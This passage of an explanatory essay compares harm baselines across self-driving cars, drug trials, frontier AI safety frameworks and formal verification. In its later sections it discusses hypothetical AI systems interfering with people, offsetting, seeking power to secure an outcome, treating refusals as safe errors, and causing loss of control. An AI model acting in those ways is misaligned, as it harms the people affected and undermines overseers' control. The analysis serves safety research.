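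### Counting Waymo's crashes

Researchers can use crash records to test the comparison with human drivers directly. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the latest peer-reviewed study of Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries was 85% below the human benchmark. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% less frequent. Vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (95% confidence interval 76% to 98%).

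Waymo has since published figures covering 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. The table gives approximate counts derived from these figures. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
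| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. Researchers include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the injury-crash rate for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

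Differences in the human benchmark also explain most of the variation between cities in Waymo's reduction of injury crashes, which is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate per million miles is similar in the two cities (0.67 and 0.56), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would therefore be well below the human rate in San Francisco but above it in Phoenix.

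The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reports its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds* says the comparison covered 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles between 2021 and 2024. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

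The order of the cities was different, though. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) says the difference may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, although they account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. This reduction in injuries is real, but it is not evidence of how well the software drives.

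The benchmark also includes older cars and bad drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the advantage, but both comparison groups still include bad drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are consistent with the insurance study's, but they cannot show how often anyone crashes.

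Death rates are much harder to compare. Koopman and Widen put the American average at about one death per 74 million miles. An automated fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 222 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and one death would raise that distance to about 350 million. The software also changes during those miles, so much of the evidence concerns versions no longer on the road.

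Even a well-chosen human baseline becomes outdated as roads get safer. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), commenting on draft EU rules, objected to basing targets on decades-old national averages and asked for a standard above current safety levels. Britain aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% by 2035. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a car with half of today's average risk will be more dangerous than the average driver of 2035.

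### A duty of care as a formula

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that crash statistics cannot establish safety in advance, partly because developers would have to repeat the test miles after each software update. It proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that expresses a driver's duty of care mathematically.

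Its best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at u. The rear car responds after ρ seconds, accelerates by at most a until then, and afterwards brakes at b or harder. The front car never brakes harder than B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

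Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

That is almost exactly the two-second gap learner drivers in Britain are taught to leave. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake as the rule prescribes. Given the assumptions, a verifier can prove that a car that follows the rule will not hit the one ahead.

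The assumptions determine what counts as reasonable:

| Changed assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 73.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car can stop instantly, as if it hit a wall | 65.4 m |

Physics limits some of these numbers, but engineers still have to decide whether a car should leave enough of a gap to stop safely if the car in front stops dead. Careful drivers normally don't, because traffic would barely move if everyone left a gap that large. Other RSS rules need similar choices, such as how fast to assume a child might run out from behind a parked van. Shalev-Shwartz et al. expect regulators to help set the values. The baseline is therefore still a careful human, expressed as a response time and a few limits on acceleration and braking.

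The RSS model has no collisions if everybody follows the rules. On a real road, the proof shows only that the car will not be to blame for a crash, and it can still be in many. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, which is only 48% below the benchmark for that type of crash. Other drivers probably caused most of these by hitting the Waymo, since IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. RSS would not count those crashes against the car, but the German rule would, because it compares total harm.

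### At least as good as the old system

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). It requires the overall risk of a new transport system to be no worse than that of any equivalent existing system. The word "overall" permits trade-offs. For example, a driverless metro's doors may injure more passengers if the system prevents enough collisions.

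The European railway standard EN 50126 has described GAMAB alongside a German alternative, minimum endogenous mortality. The German rule starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a technical system to add only a small fraction of that rate. Because this threshold is fixed, it works even for a system with no predecessor, whereas GAMAB needs a predecessor for comparison. Under GAMAB, a replacement for an old and dangerous system could also be equally dangerous and still pass. EU rules on railway risk assessment partly prevent this by accepting an existing system as a reference only if it would still qualify for approval today.

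Medical regulators often accept a new treatment that is not much worse than the standard of care, perhaps because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Before a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin, which is the largest loss they will tolerate. The treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin.

Suppose 20% of patients die on a placebo and 10% on the standard drug. The researchers want a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so they set the margin at 5 percentage points. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 100 die on the standard drug and 110 on the new one. The death rate is 1 point higher on the new drug, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 3.7 points. The new drug passes because the top of the interval is below 5 points, but it would fail with a margin of 3.

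The losses allowed by the margin can accumulate, which researchers call biocreep. If three successive drugs are each 3 points worse than the last and each becomes the new standard, the third has a death rate of 19%, barely better than the placebo. GAMAB allows no such margin, so applying it repeatedly should not let risk rise. Regulators can limit biocreep by always comparing new drugs with the best earlier treatment.

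### Fewer deaths, different people

All of these rules except RSS and the lane-keeping formula compare totals or averages. Like interventionist harm, they can therefore miss people who die but would otherwise have lived. A large enough trial would show that treatment 2 from the earlier example is non-inferior to treatment 1, despite the fatal allergic reactions.

When self-driving cars replace human drivers, nearly everyone they kill would otherwise have lived. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 road deaths a year, and a self-driving fleet cuts them to 20. Under human driving, each resident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road each year. If the fleet's crashes are unrelated to those that human drivers would have caused, then on average 0.002 of its 20 victims would have died in a crash that year under human driving. A specification that forbids leaving any individual worse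 off than under human driving would therefore reject the fleet, even though it reduces deaths by 80 a year.

If human driving is the default, the fleet saves about 100 people and kills about 20, so it scores above the default on the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues if λ is below 4. At the λ of 100 that they suggested for medicine, the fleet would have to cut deaths from 100 to less than 1 to score above it.

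Some people may want a similar margin. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require cars a hundred times as safe. In the city example, λ would be about 3 to 4 for tolerance and about 99 for broad acceptance. People may have had other reasons for their answers, such as distrust of the technology, so the study does not establish how much they penalise harm.

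Regulators usually judge safety by people's risk beforehand rather than by their outcomes. If the fleet cuts everyone's annual risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, it improves everyone's prospects, even though some people's outcomes won't improve. But risk may fall for some people and rise for others. Koopman and Widen quote Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. A 2020 European Commission report recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk. The sixth British draft principle is weaker because it rules out only a "disproportionate increase" for any group.

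Someone still has to choose the groups. Pedestrians as a whole may gain while people working at crash scenes lose, and the smaller the group, the longer it takes to collect enough evidence. Kusano and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types, but that does not rule out an increase in the rare ones. In its newer figures, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 predicted by the benchmark, and these numbers are too small to tell whether the risk fell or rose.

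A fleet can also reduce total deaths in a group while driving negligently. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining victim dies because a car rolled through a stop sign. The fleet would pass a test based on pedestrian deaths, although a human who drove that way would be negligent. Koopman and Widen therefore treat a positive balance of risks as necessary but not sufficient, and add separate requirements about negligent driving and shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

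## Existing technology as the baseline in frontier AI rules

Regulators can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because police have recorded crashes for decades. Nobody has a comparable record for the harms that most worry developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), such as a novice making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Developers therefore often ask how much a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks or other models. They call this addition the model's marginal risk, to distinguish it from the total, or absolute, risk.

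### An idea from the debate over open models

An early statement of the idea concerned open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of such models, meaning how much they add to the risk of misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of this assessment: specify the threat, analyse the risk without open models, analyse the existing defences, give evidence of the marginal risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was not good enough to establish whether the marginal risk of open models relative to older technology was low or high.

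A related policy brief suggested comparing open models either with closed models or with older technology. The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with the internet, 6% with the best closed model and 7% with a new open one. The open model adds 5 percentage points compared with the internet but only 1 compared with the closed model. If the closed model refuses to help, though, the novice's real alternative is still the internet.

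*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates what the risk would be without language models, using historical rates and case studies, but notes that loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline. For loss of control, the marginal risk is the whole risk. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours limits on marginal risk expressed in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

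### A trial with an internet-only control group

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but this does not show that a novice with a model can do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either access to language models or only the internet. About four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. On a typical single task, language models multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

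Because the control group had the internet but no language model, the trial measured the marginal risk that language models add to internet access. To measure the marginal risk that a new model adds to older ones, the researchers would have had to give the control group an older model.

The trial did not show that the added risk is small. To show that, the whole interval would have to lie below the limit, as in a non-inferiority trial. These results would satisfy a rule that bars a model from tripling a novice's success rate, but not one that bars it from doubling that rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

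### What the companies compare with

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. These frameworks are the companies' own rules for deciding when a model is dangerous and which safeguards it then needs. The table compares four of them.

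| Company and version | Compares the model with | What a competitor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For novel chemical and biological weapons, a world with 2023 models | Losing its lead ends a commitment to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For chemical and biological weapons, the tools of 2021 | A rival's weak safeguards can justify lowering its own |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For security levels, other publicly available models | Similar models with weaker security can justify a lower level |
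| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | A rival's model can keep Meta's below the critical threshold |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses more than one baseline. Its threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The policy also allows Anthropic to argue that its risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on this argument when risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how that affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve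 the risk report.

An appendix on models that could automate AI research also makes Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make strong safety arguments for such models, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their efforts.

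OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires the company to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". This sets no fixed minimum, because the permitted level falls whenever the rival's does. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

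Under its rule on security against theft, Google DeepMind may adjust a model's security level if the public already has access to models that are about as capable and less well secured. It reasons that stronger security would achieve little in that case.

Under Meta's framework, a model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model", which is a but-for test. Read literally, it means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, just as neither of two merging fires is a but-for cause of the damage. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

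### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes less allowance for overdetermination. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model can contribute materially to a disaster even if another model would have made that disaster possible anyway.

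The act still has a baseline, because it excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, a category that includes large language models. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not a rival's chatbot. This is close to comparing the model with a world before AI, but without a fixed date. If somebody posts a model's answer on a public website, a developer might argue that the act now excludes that information.

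The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it, a phrase the American Law Institute had dropped because it confused courts. The other person's conduct also had to be foreseeable and preventable. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

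Neither state's definition necessarily applies to the companies' voluntary thresholds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses California's SB 53 in separate documents, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act.

### When a rival's model makes a safeguard pointless

Comparing a model with its competitors is easiest to justify for misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a model without safeguards, refusing prevents nothing and inconveniences biologists with legitimate questions. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy.

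Williams and colleagues reply that this works for misuse only if attackers know about the unguarded model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using two models together. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon and a rival's model would help any of them, but only 60 know about it and can run it. If a better-known company drops its own safeguards, the other 40 can get help too, and the number of people with access rises by two-thirds.

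The argument is even weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users regardless of what other chatbots do, so more users mean more harm.

The comparison can mislead when applied to loss of control, because a developer's marginal risk shrinks as its rivals become more dangerous. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A second developer raises the total from 1% to 1.99%, so its marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk. But a discussion of the blog post *Marginal risk is BS* considers three developers who are each 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. Two of them together have a 96% chance of causing at least one, and the third raises this to 99.2%. Each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although the three together account for all 99.2%.

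A company also has to know that its rival's model is as capable and less protected. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to underestimate its rivals' safeguards.

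### Ten small steps

Even perfect measurements would not stop risk from accumulating. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises a risk by no more than 10% over what existing models already allow. Ten developers each release a model that raises it by 5%. Every release passes, but

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

so the risk ends up 63% higher. If every release used its full 10%, the risk would rise by 159%. This is the same process as biocreep in drug trials, but a regulator who approves drugs can at least see the whole series. Each AI developer controls only its own steps.

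*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls comparison with a developer's own earlier open release a "slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline excludes modern AI or includes the most dangerous models already available. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also warn that a shifting baseline may hide a rise in absolute risk.

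Steps this small would be nearly impossible to measure. A trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success from 50% to 52.5%. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. "No significant increase over the last model" could therefore be true of every release in the series.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that people can weaken an open model's protections by training it further, so a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm the model could lead to. It recommends deciding in advance which conditions would trigger a new evaluation.

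### A fixed date or a ceiling

A fixed reference date stops the accumulation, because no developer can move the baseline by releasing another model. If everyone measures against the risk before the first of the ten releases, the second release already fails, since two 5% increases compound to 10.25%.

A baseline fixed at a past date does not measure how much risk a company would prevent by withholding its model. If nine comparable models are already freely available, the developer of a tenth fails the test even though blocking its release would reduce the risk very little. The comparison also gets harder to make over time. In 2030, researchers who want a control group with only 2023 technology will have to find people who did not learn their skills from newer models, and give them an internet without AI-written material.

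An absolute ceiling limits the total risk, which is what people ultimately care about. Suppose the annual risk of some disaster starts at 1 in 1,000, the ceiling is 1.2 in 1,000, and each release raises the risk by 5%. The fourth release would exceed the ceiling, but only because of the three before it. A single reckless developer could also use up the whole allowance. Dividing the allowance in advance would avoid these problems, but if ten releases had to share a total rise of 10%, each could raise the risk by less than 1%. Someone would also have to estimate the total risk, which is harder than estimating a difference in risk because catastrophes are rare.

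Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that no single company can control the total risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, the research organisation where Williams and colleagues work, says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to leave promises in the policy that the company would not follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

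A company could use both baselines, comparing a model with 2023 technology to decide whether a capability is dangerous and with today's alternatives to decide which safeguards would still prevent harm. Anthropic's policy partly does this by requiring its risk reports to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when the company considers its marginal contribution small. Such acknowledgements would make a gradual rise in risk visible, but only a government or an agreement among developers could impose a risk limit on all of them.

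## Whether formal verification inherits the baseline problem

Courts, regulators and AI companies all have to choose a comparison before they can call an outcome harmful. Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI argue that people who write safety specifications face the same choice, and that a proof does not help them make it. The argument has four premises:

1. A proof shows only that a system has the property stated in its specification.
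2. A specification that rules out harm in general needs a baseline or a threshold.
3. Every known baseline or threshold permits some conduct that most people would reject.
4. Choosing among them takes a value judgement, which a verifier cannot supply.

If all four are true, verification moves the problem of defining harm into the specification without solving it.

Individual critics have made parts of this argument. Andrew Dickson concentrates on world models, arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model a human body well enough to predict what a new virus will do to it. He also points out that a bound on the risk from a DNA sequence requires a full account of what counts as harm. Zac Hatfield-Dodds has argued more generally that formal verification is overrated. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely.

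The evidence for the third premise consists of counterexamples. For instance, a threshold definition misses the harm of a genius's brain injury, and an idle machine always satisfies an inaction baseline. These cases refute particular definitions but do not prove that no better one exists. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem, but it covers only objectives that ignore what would have happened under another action.

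### Young's impossibility proof

Young uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the truth about whether a case is harmful, and let S be the specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O, in bits, before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; S) is the amount of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that

I(O; S) < H(O)

whenever harm is external to the specification. The proof has two steps. Since O is external, it contains information that S lacks. But a perfect specification would determine O completely, so no specification is perfect.

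The step from "external" to "contains information that S lacks" does not work. By definition,

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S),

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty that remains after consulting the specification. The theorem's inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, and externality does not guarantee that. A coin that lands in the next room is external to the camera filming it, yet the film settles the result. Both H(O) and I(O; S) are then 1 bit. If "external" instead means "not fully captured", the theorem assumes what it was supposed to prove.

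In the infusion example, suppose the hospital is right that welfare below 0.4 is injury, and 20% of patients fall below that level. H(O) is then about 0.72 bits, and knowing whether the property "W is at least 0.4" holds removes all of that uncertainty. Young could object that the hospital's rule is wrong about harm. That may well be true, but it is a claim about values, which information theory cannot establish.

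A related conjecture is that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm if people attach more than one meaning to the word. Young supports it by inferring from H(O) > 0 that I(O; S) must be smaller than H(O), but the coin example refutes this inference too. Ambiguity can still prevent a specification from matching everyone's use of the word. Suppose half the hospital's staff use "harm" to mean "worse than no drug" and half to mean "worse than the nurse would have done". They disagree about the patient who ended at 0.5, so no single specification can match both groups. Replacing the word with the two longer phrases removes the ambiguity, and an engineer can specify either one exactly, but the staff still have to decide which one the controller must satisfy.

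Young also proposes I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning better alignment. But a specification that labels every harmful action safe and every safe action harmful would score 1, the maximum, because its labels still determine which actions are harmful. A cautious specification can score badly. If 20% of possible actions are harmful and the specification approves only 40% of all actions, none of them harmful, it scores about 0.24.

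An incomplete specification can therefore be safe if all its errors are refusals. Young concedes that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about external reference, and suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

### What narrow properties can cover

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss specifications of this cautious kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. In reply to Dickson, defenders of guaranteed safe AI suggest, for example, that to show a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could check that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface. The verifier would not have to simulate a body, but the same test would block some useful gene therapies.

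Engineers can avoid defining harm in general if a narrower property is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Handwritten rules for limited properties are at level 3, and comprehensive safety properties are at level 6. The sceptics' second premise concerns harm in general, so it has much less force at level 3. A level 3 specification might require that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that AI hardware stops working outside a permitted area. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

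Some narrow properties contain a baseline that nobody disputes. If an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the baseline is the old program, and the new program should do what the old one did. If the old program contains an error that gives patients the wrong dose, a faithful translation preserves the error, and the proof that the two programs behave the same is still valid. Programmers accept this because they asked for a translation.

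This approach does not extend easily to a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. A verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, and those beliefs would depend on some notion of harm. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI prefer applications such as electricity grids and concede that it is a poor fit for chatbots, which are the products at issue in the wrongful death suits.

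On the difficulty of specifying general notions of harm, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the system should optimise. They are right that other approaches share this difficulty. A reward function or a human rater also relies on some comparison, often an unstated one.

But a faulty specification can do more damage in some approaches than in others. The paper itself warns of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for that measure. A human rater may notice that a case is odd and reconsider, whereas a verifier returns YES whenever the property holds, and people may trust a proof more than a rater's judgement.

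The advantage of a written specification is that others can read it. In the infusion case, the manufacturer and the patient's lawyer would still disagree, but they would soon discover that their disagreement was about which baseline to use.

### Boundaries as a way around the baseline

Another response is to seek a definition of harm that needs no baseline. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch describes boundaries as a concept missing from game theory and bargaining theory. Dalrymple hopes to apply the concept to AI safety by requiring the first powerful systems to respect the boundaries around people. *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* presents this as a minimal morality for such systems. Dalrymple commented that it gives "a fine picture of my current best hope", but said he would welcome anything better.

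One candidate for the formal version is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the state of the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. A person's blanket would be roughly their skin and senses. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports Dalrymple's view that protecting such blankets could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the blanket.

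A verifier can tell from a single run whether a knife goes through someone's skin, without comparing that run to another. But light, sound, air and food also cross people's boundaries all the time, so the specification has to distinguish poisoned air from ordinary air and a threat from a greeting. That takes some standard of what is normal. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (davidad is Dalrymple's online name) suggests that clean air and clean water would probably need specifications of their own. Those specifications would need a threshold or a baseline.

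The proposal also treats inaction much as an inaction baseline does. Giving the infusion patient a drug crosses their boundary, but a controller that never delivers the drug does not cross it and leaves the patient at 0.3. The patient's consent could make the drug permissible, but it would not oblige the controller to give it. Adding a duty to help brings back the question of whom the system must help and when.

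Where a boundary lies may also depend on what the observer knows. In *So I just want to check*, an exchange with davidad, the pseudonymous Chipmonk suggests that other people count as sovereign only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. An observer who could scan and simulate someone's brain would find no boundary there. If a specification used the AI system's own model to locate boundaries, people would lose protection as the system learned to predict them. Engineers could avoid this by fixing the boundaries in a model that people wrote and audited.

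Boundaries resemble deontology, the family of moral theories that judge acts by rules and duties. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) notes that deontology looks attractive as a target for AI systems because it is popular and relatively tractable. But *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* includes the objection that no finite set of duties would ensure humanity's survival, and that a rule against interfering with boundaries could lead to a dystopia.

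### A constraint instead of a penalty

The impact measures discussed earlier subtract a penalty from the system's reward. A verifier can instead treat the same comparison as a limit and reject any plan that exceeds it. This changes what happens when the baseline is bad:

| Problem | Penalty in the reward | Proved constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Interference, when nothing may change from the starting state | The system gains by stopping someone from eating the sushi | Only plans that stop the person pass. If none can, every plan fails |
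| Offsetting, when the final state must match inaction | The system gains by putting the rescued vase back to break | The system must put the vase back or never rescue it |
| Delayed effects, when each step is compared only with doing nothing at that step | The penalty misses a slow overdose | The constraint misses it too |
| A very large reward for the task | The reward can outweigh the penalty | The reward cannot justify a violation |
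| Impact that is already within the limit | The system still gains by reducing it | The system has no reason to reduce it |

A constraint that no plan can satisfy is often better than an incentive to interfere, because engineers learn before deployment that something is wrong with the specification. A system with a penalty may instead take the sushi away. But refusing to act can also cause harm, as in the drought example.

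Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, proposes penalising plans that make the world diverge from a status quo in which no powerful AI system acts. He acknowledges that, by default, this penalty rewards a system for controlling irrelevant parts of the world so that they develop as predicted. His remedy is to keep the model largely agnostic about human behaviour by including many possible human actions without assigning them probabilities. The system would then try to limit the worst divergence across those possibilities.

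Whether this works depends on how the model pairs the two courses of events. If the model assumes the person makes the same choice about eating the sushi in both, leaving it alone causes no divergence. Taking it away does cause one if the person would have eaten it, so the system leaves it. But if the model lets the choices differ, the person might eat in one and not in the other even when the system leaves the sushi alone. The worst case is then equally bad for both plans, and the system has no reason to leave the sushi. A commenter asked Dalrymple how he would define divergence, given that almost anything the system does will have unpredictable effects on the future.

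The last row of the table describes both a strength and a weakness of constraints. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the system has no incentive to go further. *A list of core AI safety problems* explains that, in an uncertain world, a system can always make a good outcome slightly more probable by gaining power. Dalrymple therefore suggests capping the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%.

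A constraint gives a system no reason to be safer than its limit requires. Suppose a robot must keep its chance of breaking a vase below 1%. One route has a 0.9% chance, and another has a 0.1% chance but scores 0.1 points lower. Both routes satisfy the constraint, so the robot takes the riskier one. If the limit were replaced by a 20-point penalty for breaking the vase, the extra risk would lower the riskier route's expected score by 0.16 points, and the robot would take the safer route. But with only the penalty, the robot would also break the vase deliberately for any shortcut worth more than 20 points, which the constraint forbids. A designer who wants both kinds of protection can use a constraint and a penalty together.

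### Requiring every baseline at once

If each baseline has its own faults, an engineer might require the system to satisfy all of them. Suppose the infusion controller turns out to have a better option than its usual dose, one that brings the patient to 0.65:

| Action | Final welfare | Inaction (0.3) | Threshold (0.4) | Starting state (0.6) | Nurse (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | 0.65 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
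| Usual dose | 0.5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Nothing | 0.3 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No option, including doing nothing, passes all four tests. With one patient and one scale of welfare, passing all four only requires meeting the highest baseline, so the other three tests are redundant. If passing any one test is enough, a controller only has to meet the lowest baseline, which it can do by staying idle.

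The specification also has to define what happens when every option fails. Shutting down the controller leaves the patient at 0.3, the worst result in the table, while choosing the option with the smallest shortfall leaves the patient at 0.65. Handing over to a nurse would be better still, but only if one is available.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. If the hospital weighted the four tests equally, the best action would score 0.75, the usual dose 0.5 and doing nothing 0.25. The ranking is sensible, but if the hospital required a score of 0.9, it would still reject all three options.

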